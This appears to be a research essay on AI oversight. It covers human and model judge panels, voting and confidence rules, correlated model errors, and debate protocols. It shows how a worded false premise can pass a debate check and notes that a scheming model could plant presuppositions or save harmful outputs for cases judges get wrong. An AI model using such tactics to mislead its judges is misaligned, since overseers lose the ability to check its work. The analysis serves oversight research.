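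Still, an invented example shows how it might work. A hundred judges have the laboratory's log and a form with the extra option "This question can't be answered in this form". Of these, 36 choose that option and 64 answer the question. Each judge then predicts what percentage of the others objected, and the predictions average 15%. Objections are 21 percentage points more common than predicted, so the objection wins, although most judges accepted the second test.

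The form has to offer the objection as an answer so that it can be counted. The judges who notice the problem should also expect most others to miss it. If the 64 who answered expect 5% of judges to object and the 36 who objected expect 33%, the average prediction is 15%. The objectors' prediction could be much higher, though. With everything else unchanged, the objection would still win unless they expected more than about 91% of the panel to object.

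When a question is sound, much smaller errors in the judges' predictions can produce the wrong result. Suppose there really was a second test and 8% of judges object by mistake. If they expect 30% of the panel to object and everyone else again expects 5%, the average prediction is 7%. The mistaken objection is then "surprisingly popular", and the overseer rejects a sound question. This can't happen in the two-worlds argument, because people there know how often others object to sound questions and never predict less than that. Real judges may not know this, but an overseer could tell them beforehand how many people objected to some earlier questions, both sound and faulty.

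She also has to collect each answer before asking for the prediction, because a judge who has to estimate how many people will object may start looking for something to object to. That might improve the judge's own answer, but the panel would no longer be answering the original form, and the Moses rates would be a poor guide to its answers.

Judges with a stake in the outcome could distort the vote by predicting dishonestly. Prelec and colleagues suggest a scoring scheme called the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards accurate predictions. It also scores each answer by the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. In the invented case, an objection scores ln(36/15), or about 0.88, and an ordinary answer scores ln(64/85), or about −0.28.

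Neither the scoring nor the rule helps judges who have seen only the sub-question and one sentence of the report. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the answer best supported by incomplete or misleading evidence may be wrong.

### Stopping the question after one objection

In a panel of five, a single objection is 20% of the vote, which exceeds a prediction of 15%. With few judges, the surprisingly popular rule can therefore amount to a simpler rule, in which one objection stops the question and the overseer looks at the records before she accepts any answer.

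If five judges each detect a false presupposition 35.9% of the time and err independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.641⁵, or about 11%. A rule that flags a question when at least one judge objects therefore catches about 89% of faulty questions, compared with 25% for a majority vote. The 89% is somewhat too high because some questions are harder than others, and the extra detections on easy questions don't make up for the extra misses on hard ones. If questions vary as much as in the model fitted by Beucler and colleagues, the rule catches roughly 85%.

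The same five judges will also stop questions that have nothing wrong with them. In the first experiment by Beucler and colleagues, 8% of unhurried answers to sound questions were wrong. If all of those errors were objections, the chance that at least one of five judges would object to a sound question would be 1 − 0.92⁵, or 34%. The true figure for that experiment must be lower, since people who got sound questions wrong mainly chose "Don't know" or a wrong answer. But Speckmann and Unkelbach's students objected to about 11% of sound questions in the experiments with money, and at that rate five judges would stop 44% of them.

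False alarms add up over a long argument. If each judge objects to 8% of sound questions, the overseer would needlessly stop a sound twenty-step argument about seven times on average, and the chance of no stops is about 1 in 4,000. If only a quarter of the errors were objections, so that each judge objected to 2% of sound questions, the chance of at least one false stop would still be 87%.

An overseer can also require two objections, or recruit more judges and set the threshold somewhere between one objection and a majority. The next table uses the same two rates, 35.9% for faulty questions and 8% for sound ones, and the same assumption that the judges are independent.

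| Objections needed to stop a question | Faulty questions stopped | Sound questions stopped | At least one false stop in twenty sound steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 25% | 0.5% | 9% |
| 2 of 5 | 59% | 5% | 67% |
| 1 of 5 | 89% | 34% | over 99.9% |
| 5 of 25 | 97% | 5% | 60% |
| 6 of 25 | 93% | 1% | 22% |

Pooling works again with 25 judges because, as a panel grows, the share of objections settles near 36% on a faulty question and near 8% on a sound one. Any threshold between those two levels will separate the two kinds of question once the panel is large enough. The majority rule fails because its 50% threshold is above both levels. The surprisingly popular rule also uses a threshold, but derives it from the judges' predictions. Here the overseer chooses the threshold herself, so she needs to know roughly how often people object to each kind of question.

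No single threshold works for every wording. According to the same model, roughly one distorted question in ten draws objections from fewer than 20% of people. A very large panel with a 20% threshold would miss all of those, and an AI that writes the sub-questions has an incentive to find more of them. Lowering the threshold would catch some of them but cause more false stops.

How much the false stops matter depends on what a stop costs. Consider an argument with one faulty step and nineteen sound ones. When one objection in five is enough, only about one stop in eight is justified, whereas with five in 25 about half are. If the objection reads "the log shows one test", the overseer can check it in a minute and may not mind a few wasted checks. An unexplained press of a button could send her through forty pages. Requiring objectors to name the false presupposition would make each stop cheaper,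 and might also discourage people from objecting on a vague suspicion. (An AI system set up to argue against the report could raise objections too.)

### Giving confident judges more weight

If the judges who notice the missing test are more confident than those who don't, an overseer might only need to ask each judge how confident they are, without using predictions or special thresholds. UK AISI raised the possibility of weighting answers by confidence, and there is good evidence that this works on ordinary questions.

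Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, had people answer alone, then matched them into pairs and took the more confident partner's answer to each question. He first adjusted the confidence ratings so that people who are always sure of themselves would not dominate. When the task was to spot which of two brief displays contained an odd item, this method was right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better partner.

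He then used tasks with many misleading items, in which people judged which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger. Where most people were right, the more confident partner's answers were 85.9% correct, again better than the better partner's 82.5%. Where most people were wrong, following the more confident partner gave only 19.9% correct answers, worse than following either the better partner (26.6%) or the worse one (25.2%). The less confident partner's answers did best, at 31.9%. An overseer can't use this, because she would have to know already which questions fool most people.

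Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, calls the underlying pattern the consensuality principle: confidence goes with the answer that most people give, whether or not it is correct. If two people are asked whether Norway's capital is Oslo or Copenhagen, the more confident one is more likely to be right, but the reverse is true if they are asked whether Australia's capital is Canberra or Sydney. Koriat's explanation is that people draw a few clues from a largely shared stock and feel confident when the clues agree. Most of what people know about Sydney suggests a capital, so people who choose it tend to feel confident.

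Asking one judge twice and keeping the more confident answer doesn't avoid the problem. When Koriat's participants repeated the line and shape tasks a week later, their two sets of answers correlated at 0.63, while answers from different people correlated at 0.02. On the misleading items, the more confident answers were 24.1% correct, no better than the average of 25.0%.

Prelec and colleagues show that even perfectly calibrated confidence can be useless. They construct versions of the two capital-city questions in which ideal reasoners cast the same votes with the same confidence, but the correct answers differ. Only the predictions tell the two cases apart:

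| In the constructed example | Philadelphia (correct answer: no) | Columbia (correct answer: yes) |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those voting no | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share voting yes | 81% | 42% |

Any rule that uses only the first three rows must give the same verdict on both questions, so it gets one of them wrong.

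Confidence looks more useful on the Moses question. In the quick answers of the first experiment by Beucler and colleagues, people who objected averaged 93.7% confidence and people who missed the distortion averaged 72.1%, so confidence favoured the minority. A likely reason is that people who object have remembered Noah, which rules the question out, while people comparing two wavy lines have nothing so decisive to go on. That explanation may not be reliable, because people who said no to Philadelphia presumably remembered Harrisburg, yet Prelec and colleagues found them about as confident as those who said yes.

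Even with a gap of more than 20 points, the result depends on how the overseer turns confidence into votes. If she weights each answer in proportion to its confidence, objections make up 25% of the vote among the quick answers, up from 20% unweighted. Among the unhurried answers, they would make up 42% if confidence were the same, so the objection loses in both cases.

A steeper rule weights each answer by the logarithm of its odds. Someone who is 93.7% sure gives odds of about 15 to 1 and someone who is 72.1% sure gives about 2.6 to 1, so an objector counts for nearly three times as much as a person who accepts the question. The objection then wins among the unhurried answers with 61% of the weight, but still loses among the quick ones. These results are rough because they treat everyone as having the average confidence. The rule would also need a way to handle judges who claim to be 100%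 sure, since their weight would be infinite.

The gap in confidence may also shrink on the questions that fool the most people. People who miss these distortions show less doubt. Those who caught them in the first experiment were less confident, although the later experiments did not clearly confirm this. A rule tuned on easy distortions could therefore fail on hard ones, and adding more judges would not help with those.

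### Letting the judges talk

A judge who remembers that the log has a single entry has only one of the five votes, but if the judges can talk to each other, that judge can show the other four the entry.

Whether this works depends partly on whether someone can demonstrate the answer. Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, summarises the conditions that Laughlin and Ellis set out in 1986. The person with the right answer must understand it and be able and willing to demonstrate it, and the others must know enough to accept the demonstration. The missing test meets most of these conditions when the judges have the log, because anybody can count the entries. But a judge with two hundred sub-questions left may not be willing to hold up four colleagues over what looks like a slip in the wording.

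Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) studied problems with demonstrably correct answers. According to Koriat, many participants changed their minds when they read an argument against their answer, however confident they had been. When people worked alone and then in groups, the groups tended to adopt the correct answer if any member had found it, even if that member was less confident than those who were wrong. Trouche and his colleagues concluded that arguments explain the success of such groups better than confidence does.

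If false presuppositions behave like those problems, a group of five would catch one whenever at least one member notices it. At the Moses rate, that is 89% of the time, the same as under the rule that one objection stops the question. This figure is a calculation that assumes one person who notices will always speak up and convince the rest. Discussion could also settle many of the false alarms, because when a judge wrongly says there was no second test, a colleague can point to it in the log.

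When nobody can prove the answer, discussion can raise or lower accuracy, as Koriat's own experiments show. He had 40 pairs of students judge geographical statements, first alone and then together, with no time limit. Some of the statements, such as "Lima, Peru is west of Miami, Florida", mislead most people (Lima is slightly further east). Discussion raised accuracy from 79% to 89% on the ordinary statements but lowered it from 34% to 21% on the misleading ones.

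If the partners' errors were independent, the pairs would have got about 57% of the misleading statements right had a correct partner always persuaded the other, and 12% had both partners needed to be right beforehand. They got 21%, which is much closer to the second figure. A student who thought that Lima lay further east had no map to prove it, and the partner's picture of South America below North America was equally plausible. When partners disagreed, the more confident one prevailed about 65% of the time, ignoring ties, but on the misleading statements the more confident partner was more often wrong.

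Discussion also made the students surer of their mistakes. On misleading statements that the pairs got wrong, average confidence rose from 80% before discussion to 84% after. When the students later answered alone again, their accuracy on the misleading statements recovered only to 26%, below the original 34%. An overseer who asks judges to vote again after talking would see more agreement and more confidence, and might take both as signs that the answers had improved.

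Pairs who start with the same mistake have little to discuss. In Koriat's other experiment, where students compared the lengths of irregular lines, partners who had chosen the same line always kept it as their joint answer. Their confidence rose from 75% to 83%, though they talked for only about six seconds on average, compared with 73 seconds for partners who disagreed. In a group of five judges at the Moses rate, nobody notices the false presupposition about 11% of the time. When that happens, the judges would probably discuss how much the second test reduced the error.

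The overseer can limit the damage by collecting private answers first, as Koriat did. She then has a record of any objection, even if the others talk the objector out of it, and can check the log herself. She can also open a discussion only when somebody has objected, and begin with the reason for the objection, so a hesitant judge doesn't have to interrupt.

Judges without the log are in the position of Koriat's students without a map. A judge may suspect that there was no second test but has no evidence to show the others. One person with the log is enough to change that. In the earlier example, where 71 judges without the log outvoted 30 who had it, any one of the 30 could have shown it to the others in a discussion.

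## Panels of language models used as judges

An overseer who cannot find enough attentive people could put her sub-questions to language models, or add a few models to a human panel. Models are cheap to run. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested judges small enough to run on one graphics card, and the best of them marked other models' answers correctly about 90% of the time with a one-word verdict. A model also doesn't tire after two hundred sub-questions, and it can reread the laboratory's log before each one.

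The other hope is that models make different mistakes from people and from one another, so that one judge catches what another misses. Researchers have tested panels of models mainly on errors of fact, law and reasoning, and none of the panel studies below measured errors on false presuppositions.

### What a vote among models adds

Laddha and colleagues showed each judge a question, the correct answer and another model's solution, and asked whether the solution was right. They then formed all ten possible three-judge panels from the five best judges. The best panel scored 89.61% and the weakest scored 88.82%. The best single judge scored 89.55%, so the best panel's gain over it is small enough that it could be due to chance.

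In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies decide whether the first sentence in a pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct. Over 1,000 pairs, the errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

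Fifteen models answered 305 multiple-choice questions in a test that Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) describe in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* For *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) gave three models the same search results and asked them whether events that people had bet on had taken place. The table compares each panel's vote with its best member:

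| Study and task | Models | Vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laddha and colleagues, marking answers | 3 | 89.61% | 89.55% |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, a second set of sentence pairs | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, choosing between two hypotheses | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Kohli, choosing the better of two replies | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Manrique and colleagues, Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
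| Kota, settling bets (votes weighted by confidence) | 3 | 83.4% | 82.4% |

Only Kota's panel beat its best member by at least one percentage point. But this comparison puts voting at a disadvantage, because the researchers needed the answer key to tell which model was best. On Colombian law, the fifteen models averaged about 75%, so the vote did nearly ten points better than a model picked at random would on average. It also beat eleven of the fifteen. An overseer who doesn't know which model to trust therefore gains from a vote. If she can first test the models on questions whose premises she has checked, she may do better using only the model that scores highest.

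At least one of the fifteen models chose the correct option on 98.4% of the legal questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively know the answer and that voting fails to recover it. But each question had four options, so at least one of fifteen judges guessing at random would be correct 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). An overseer can therefore learn very little from the 98.4% figure about how much knowledge a better voting rule could recover.

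### Why the models go wrong together

When models missed a question about Colombian law, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency on a much larger scale. Among 71 models answering questions with four options, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models answering questions with up to ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

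Kim and colleagues also looked for what predicts this agreement. Two models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, by about 2 percentage points in the smaller group and 7 in the larger. In the larger group, sharing a basic architecture added about 8 points. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers allowed for these other factors. In the smaller group, their estimates imply that two models of average accuracy give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both get wrong, and that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate do so for about 74%.

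An overseer who picks the best model from each company may end up with a less varied panel. When Kohli did this, the effective number of judges fell from 2.18 to 1.93. In each of the three pairs of models with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies.

Difficulty that people also experience accounted for at most about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Kohli estimated this by simulating models that err independently but do worse on items where the hundred people disagreed more. Most of the models' shared error therefore had other causes, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to combine human and model judgments.

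Other ways of producing variety have not worked well. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models and found that repeated samples from one model were nearly identical, with a median correlation of 1.00 between their hidden scores. The median was about 0.6 for freely available models from different families. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to only 3.51 independent ones, and changing the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors. When Kohli asked the models to reason step by step, their errors became slightly more correlated.

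Kohli also reworded the instructions, with almost no effect, but kept the sentence pairs the same. This leaves open whether rewording a sub-question would help, especially if the new wording asks directly how many tests there were.

The judges may also share errors with the model they are judging. Kim and colleagues had one model grade others by comparing their answers with its own. It overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked an answer as correct whenever both had made the same mistake, and the effect was stronger for models from the judge's company. If a model invents a second test, another model from the same company may be a poor choice to check for it.

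### When one model disagrees with the rest

He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, tried to identify when a lone dissenter is right. Three models from different companies answered 1,754 questions and then argued for two rounds. They ended up split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone model was right on 175 of those (25.5%). Always siding with the minority would therefore lose far more correct answers than it gained.

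The researchers trained a small statistical classifier to decide when to overturn the majority. It used 22 features of the argument, such as whether the lone model kept its position, introduced new evidence or had its reasoning endorsed. It overturned 48 verdicts, 39 of them correctly, and raised accuracy 1.71 percentage points above the majority's 74.3%. GPT-4o, acting as an arbiter on the same arguments, corrected 70 wrong verdicts but overturned 94 correct ones, which lowered accuracy by 1.37 points.

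The classifier beat the majority but recovered only 39 of the 175 cases. The gain may also be smaller on new questions, because He and colleagues set a separate cut-off for each of six sets of questions using the same answers they scored the classifier on. With one cut-off for all six sets, the gain was at most 1.08 points.

The classifier recovered 11 of 16 correct minorities on arithmetic problems but only 3 of 54 on common-sense questions. In arithmetic, a dissenter can point to the wrong step, and a dissenter in the laboratory could point to the single entry in the log. But someone has to dissent first, and on 15.7% of all the questions none of the three models ended with the right answer, compared with 10% on which a lone dissenter was right.

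Letting models argue until they agree can make their answers less accurate. In Kota's experiment, discussion lowered accuracy to about 76%, which was less than each of the three models achieved alone. Kota attributes this to confidently wrong models persuading the others. Laddha and colleagues also found that no debate they tried did as well as its strongest participant alone.

Li and Hai had more success changing the number of approvals a panel needs. They chose each threshold according to how serious false acceptances and false rejections were, which reduced the average loss from errors by about 16% compared with a majority vote. Choosing thresholds as if the models erred independently would have achieved roughly four fifths of that reduction. An overseer who mainly wants to avoid false acceptances could therefore reject a question after a few objections, without first measuring how the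 models' errors are related.

### What this suggests about false presuppositions

The 60% and 87% figures describe wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, so neither is an estimate of how often models miss the same presupposition. It is still reasonable to expect them to do so, because they read the same wording and learned from text by people who routinely accept ordinary presuppositions without comment.

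All fifteen models missed the same five questions on the Colombian test. On two of these, the correct option was "both" or "none", and Manrique and colleagues observe that models tend to choose a concrete, plausible option over one of this kind. This is a small hint that models used as judges may also avoid answering "This question can't be answered in this form", since that too means passing over several plausible answers. Another of the five questions depended on a document that the models had not received, so they were in the same position as a judge without the log.

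However, instructions have a large effect on whether a model challenges a premise, as the tests of Gemini 3 Flash on patients' questions showed. Models that share most of their errors when they answer a question might share fewer when they list its presuppositions, though nobody seems to have measured this.

A model trained to predict human ratings can also repeat the raters' mistakes. Suppose 64% of raters answer "How much did the second test reduce the error?" and 36% object to its premise. If developers train the model on the majority's response, it learns to accept the question, and the better it learns, the more closely its mistakes match the raters'. Adding it to the panel would then be like counting the same majority twice. A model trained to predict the whole split would be more useful, because an overseer could act on a prediction that 36% of raters would object. It would still miss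 any false premise that nearly all the raters had missed.

### Mixed panels of people and models

People seem to share fewer errors than models do, but the comparisons are weak. Kohli estimates that ten people labelling the sentence pairs and similar items would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges. But Kohli counts people's most common label as correct, so a large enough human panel can never be wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters, but takes that range from earlier work instead of testing people on the same questions.

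For a panel of people and models, the overseer needs to know how often the models miss the same false presuppositions as the people. Suppose most people miss the false presupposition in 60 of 100 questions, and two models each catch 50 of the 100. The first model's misses are unrelated to people's, so it catches about 30 of the 60. The second catches all 40 that most people catch, but only 10 of the other 60. Despite their equal detection rates, the first model catches about three times as many of the ones most people miss. The correlation between the model's misses and the human majority's is zero for the first model and about 0.82 for the second.

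To measure this, researchers would have to give people and models identically worded false-presupposition questions and compare their misses question by question. The models would be shown to add something if their misses correlated only weakly with people's and they caught a reasonable share of the false presuppositions that most people miss. The set would also need to include sound questions, as would a test for choosing human judges.

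Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, asked 136 people and four models whether photographs of the kind used in civil disputes, such as a damaged car or spoiled food, were genuine or made by AI. The people's errors were largely uncorrelated with the models' errors, but the four models' errors were strongly correlated with one another.

Even so, adding these models to a majority vote could have made it less accurate. On fakes from the hardest image generator, people were right 48.5% of the time and the models 5.9%. If all errors were independent, five people would reach a correct majority about 47% of the time, but three people and two models would do so only about 16% of the time. However, the models never called a genuine photograph fake, so an overseer could have rejected any image that a model called fake without losing a genuine photograph in this test. Low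 correlation between judges' errors is useful only if the rule for combining their answers suits what each kind of judge does well.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a rule that used an AI rater's label where the AI was confident and people's majority label elsewhere. This combination was significantly more accurate than the AI alone, which was in turn more accurate than people's majority labels (80.6% correct). The rule worked partly because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the cases where the AI was unsure.

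Kota proposes a similar division of work. All three models agreed with high confidence on 47% of questions, and they were right on 97.87% of those. People would settle the rest. Both arrangements can miss a false presupposition, because if the models confidently accept the second test, the question never reaches a person who might object to it. An overseer could reduce this risk by sending people a random sample of the questions on which the models agree.

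Some studies have given models questions much like the one about Moses. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) includes a question about who designed the Sagrada Familia, "located in Madrid" (it is in Barcelona), and one version of GPT-3 missed the error in such questions 72% of the time. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) used 54 sentences that Hannon and Daneman had tested on people. With the human answers to those sentences, researchers could calculate how strongly people's errors correlate with models' errors, but no one seems to have published that correlation for either those early models or current ones.

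## A debate protocol that samples human raters

The panels discussed so far answer every sub-question, so longer arguments need more human judgements. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to use fewer. Two AI models argue about a result, a person judges the dispute, and training rewards the winner. The models have more knowledge of the subject than the judge, so they can narrow the dispute to a single step, and the judge only has to examine that step.

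*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives a version with mathematical guarantees. Its motivating example is a model that drafts legal contracts. Every passage has to be right, because a misplaced comma can cost millions, but having experts read a whole contract to produce one training label would be too expensive. The protocol is called "doubly-efficient" because a model that defends the right answer needs to do little more work than solving the problem takes, and the number of questions put to people doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

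### One model writes, the other may stop it

The overseer starts with a plan in ordinary language. In an example from the paper, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. She plans to search the literature, leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and analyse these statistically. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes judgement, and there may be hundreds to assess.

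One model, the defender, carries out the plan and writes down every step along with the material that step depends on. A second model, the challenger, may stop the debate at any step. In the simplest version of the protocol, people always give the same answer to the same question. If the defender's conclusion is wrong, at least one step must be wrong given the steps before it. The challenger points to that step, a person checks it, and the defender loses. If every step is right, the challenger has no error to point to. One human answer therefore settles the debate, however long the argument is.

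The mathematics represents people as a human oracle, which answers each question with a 0 or a 1 and doesn't show how it reached the answer. The oracle can also represent search results or sensor readings, so it could include a laboratory's log. During training, the two models use what they have learned to predict people's answers. Only the verifier, the procedure that settles the dispute, queries real people.

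### When people disagree about a step

People often give different answers to the same question, so the fuller version of the protocol treats each answer as a random draw. It works like this:

1. At each step, the defender states the probability that a person would say yes. For "Does this study have a clear flaw?" it might state 75%.
2. The two models produce a random number between 0 and 1. Each supplies a number without seeing the other's, and they add the two and drop any whole part. If either model chooses at random, the result is random, so neither can rig it alone.
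3. If the result is no higher than the stated probability, the defender records "yes" for that step, and otherwise "no". At 75%, it leaves the study out three times in four.
4. If the challenger thinks the stated probability is wrong, it stops the debate. The verifier then puts the question to people r times and compares the share who say yes with the stated probability. The challenger wins if the two differ by 1/(4d) or more, and the defender wins if they are closer.
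5. If the challenger never stops the debate, the outcome of the last step stands.

In the caffeine example, the challenger stops the debate when the defender leaves out a study after stating a probability of 75%. The verifier asks raters whether the study has the flaw, and the defender wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 75%. If 95% said yes, the defender would lose, even though nearly all the raters considered the study flawed. The verifier is checking the defender's prediction of how the raters would answer, and 75% would be too low.

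### How many answers the check needs

The values of r and d depend on K, which measures how sensitive the final result is to small changes in human answers. If the share of people who say yes changes by at most one percentage point on every question, the probability that the plan ends in "yes" changes by less than K points. A plan that picks one question at random and uses one person's answer has a K of about 1. K can be as high as 40 for an argument with forty steps that must all pass. Such an argument is certain to pass if everyone approves every step, but its chance of passing drops to 67% if 99% approve each step.

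The protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up, and r to 192 × d² × ln 100, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| K | d | Tolerance, 1/(4d) | Human answers, r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 0.17 percentage points | 20 million |
| 10 | 1,500 | 0.017 points | 2 billion |
| 40 | 6,000 | 0.004 points | 32 billion |

The number 150 limits the damage from errors too small to detect. If every stated probability is within 1/d of the true one, the probability of the final result is off by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150. The 192 comes from a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from the true value. With N independent answers, the chance of an error of s or more is below

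2 × e^(−s²N/3).

Setting s to 1/(8d) and N to r makes this 2/100, so the sample is accurate to within 1/(8d) at least 98% of the time. An error of 1/(8d) uses half the tolerance, and the other half allows for a small error in the defender's own estimate.

The main theorem assumes that if people answered every question in the plan, it would end in "yes" more than two thirds of the time when the right answer is yes, and less than one third of the time when it is no. Under that assumption, a defender who follows the protocol and argues for a correct "yes" wins at least 60% of debates, whatever the challenger does. A defender who argues for an incorrect "yes" wins at most 40% against a challenger who follows the protocol. Repeating the debate and taking the majority outcome makes the result as reliable as the overseer wants.

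Nobody could collect 32 billion answers about one step, but the exact constants matter less than how the number of answers needed grows with the length of the argument. An argument a thousand times longer needs no more human answers if K stays the same. The Chernoff bound used in the proof is also loose. Hoeffding's inequality, another standard bound, gives the same accuracy with a sixth of the answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues verified the theorem in Lean, a program that checks proofs, using somewhat different constants, which they advise readers to trust over the printed ones. With the printed constants and a K of 1, the protocol saves human effort only on arguments that would otherwise take more than 20 million answers.

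### A false presupposition that passes

The water report illustrates what the check leaves out. One of its sub-questions is "Did the second test reduce the error?", but there was no second test, and the oracle allows only yes or no. If people respond as they did to distorted questions like the one about Moses, where about 64% of unhurried answers contained no objection, then about 64% of raters will say yes. The other 36% or so will notice the mistake but can only object by saying no.

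The defender predicts 64%. If the challenger stops the debate because the log records only one test, the verifier collects the raters' answers, finds that about 64% said yes, and declares the defender the winner. The share who said yes would typically differ from 64% by about 5 percentage points with 100 answers, half a point with 10,000, and a hundredth of a point with 20 million. Larger samples confirm the prediction more firmly but provide no evidence about whether the laboratory ran a second test.

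A challenger that follows the protocol wouldn't stop the debate here. It should stop only when the defender's stated probability differs by at least 1/(2d) from its own estimate of what people would say, and here both figures are 64%. A defender that stated 0%, on the grounds that there was no second test, would lose. Training therefore rewards both models for predicting how people will respond to the wording. Once the models are in use, nobody asks people anything, and the developer trusts the defender's output unless the challenger points out a flaw.

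Pooling answers inside the plan makes this worse. If the plan takes the majority of five answers to each question, it accepts the second test about 75% of the time, by the same calculation as for the Moses question. If every other step is certain to pass, the plan then calls the water safe about 75% of the time, which is above the two-thirds mark. The theorem doesn't protect the overseer from the false presupposition under either reading of "the right answer". If it means the one that people's answers lead to, it is "safe", and the theorem guarantees that a defender can win with it. If it means the truth about the water, the plan doesn't reliably find it, so the theorem doesn't apply.

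The challenger also can't tell the raters what it knows. They see only the question and the earlier steps it depends on, because that is the material the defender's prediction was about. Adding "the log shows only one test" would change the question and the share of yes answers to predict. An overseer might still want to add it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that people change wrong judgements after a debate. It also warns that people often rely on prior beliefs and biases, which advanced systems may learn to exploit.

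The sample includes the 36% who say no, but the verifier uses their answers only to check the prediction. Because a "no" is ambiguous, an overseer would need a separate button for objections before she could use one of the lower thresholds discussed earlier to stop the step.

### The two assumptions behind the check

The protocol assumes that each oracle response is "an independent {0,1}-valued random variable". This is reasonable when people read the same question separately, even if its wording misleads most of them.

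The tolerance is so narrow, though, that even a very weak correlation between raters' answers would make the check unreliable. If the correlation were 0.0001, perhaps because the raters had all seen the same news that morning, the share who say yes would keep a standard deviation of about 0.48 percentage points no matter how many people answered. That is nearly three times the tolerance for a K of 1, so a defender who correctly predicted 64% would fail about three times in four. Any practical version would need a much wider tolerance.

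The second assumption appears in the discussion of contracts, where Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that "correctness is defined by human judgement". This is reasonable because a contract clause means what a court would take it to mean, and there may be no other standard to check it against. Human judgements are also the main feedback developers have when they train a model to do what people intend. Treating those judgements as a black box also makes two competing models necessary, because the classical theorems about verifying a single powerful model's claims fail once the computation depends on a black box.

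The assumption also separates the problem of writing a plan that would give the right result if people carried it out in full from the problem of getting the same result in a short debate. The theorem solves the second problem. An overseer who worries about false presuppositions can address them in the plan, for example by including the instruction "First check in the log how many tests the laboratory ran." If the defender then claimed that the log showed two, the challenger could stop the debate at that step, and the log would settle the dispute.

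This defence is good but limited. The number of tests isn't a matter of judgement in the way the meaning of a clause is, and the overseer has to think of the instruction in advance. In another version of the protocol, the researcher asks only whether caffeine improves learning, and the defender, not the overseer, writes the plan, justifies each step and carries it out. The overseer's standing instructions are to check that every step of the plan is clearly correct and then execute it. People may therefore judge sub-questions worded by the defender, along with the defender's justification for asking them.

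Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that "human judgement is fallible in many ways" and expect any real oracle to be flawed, partly because developers usually train a model to imitate human judgements from a limited sample. They think the theorem deals with part of the problem, since each answer can be random and the plan only has to do somewhat better than guessing.

They leave open whether debate can work when the oracle answers some questions wrongly. They suggest studying this by assuming either that the errors are few but can fall anywhere, or that they fall on a random subset of questions. The first assumption fits false presuppositions better if a model can choose the wording, because the model can put the presuppositions where they help its argument.

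### What later protocols assume about people

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) explicitly distinguish random from shared error in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out how a developer might argue that an AI agent doing research inside the company won't sabotage it. In their sketch, a model trained to imitate human judgement decides the debates, and that judgement may be an average or a sample of several people's. They write that random errors "should wash out" during training, which leaves systematic errors as the concern. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) likewise recommends more samples for random noise and different questions for systematic error.

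The safety case therefore depends on two claims, that people's systematic error is small enough and that the imitation adds little more. Buhl and colleagues suggest supporting the first with trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where the judges' verdicts can be compared with known answers. They list three objections to this evidence: nobody knows how small is small enough, results in mathematics may not apply to other fields, and people may have undiscovered biases. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure. Trial debates with planted false presuppositions would help address the last objection for this kind of error.

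They also describe a way to mislead judges that resembles a smuggled premise. A model could define the same term differently in different parts of an argument, and people who see only the final sub-questions would miss the inconsistency. Their sketch treats every remaining error as if it had the worst possible consequences, because a scheming model could save its harmful outputs for cases that the judges get wrong. It therefore applies only where it would take many such errors to cause a disaster.

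The sketch relies on a newer protocol from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025). Doubly-efficient debate requires the defender to write out the whole argument. Earlier protocols avoided this by splitting a claim into parts and pursuing only one, but a dishonest model could split the claim so that neither model could find the false part. In the new protocol, an estimator gives a probability for each part, and a prover chooses one part and challenges its estimate as too high or too low. In the last round, the verifier compares the estimate with the human answer.

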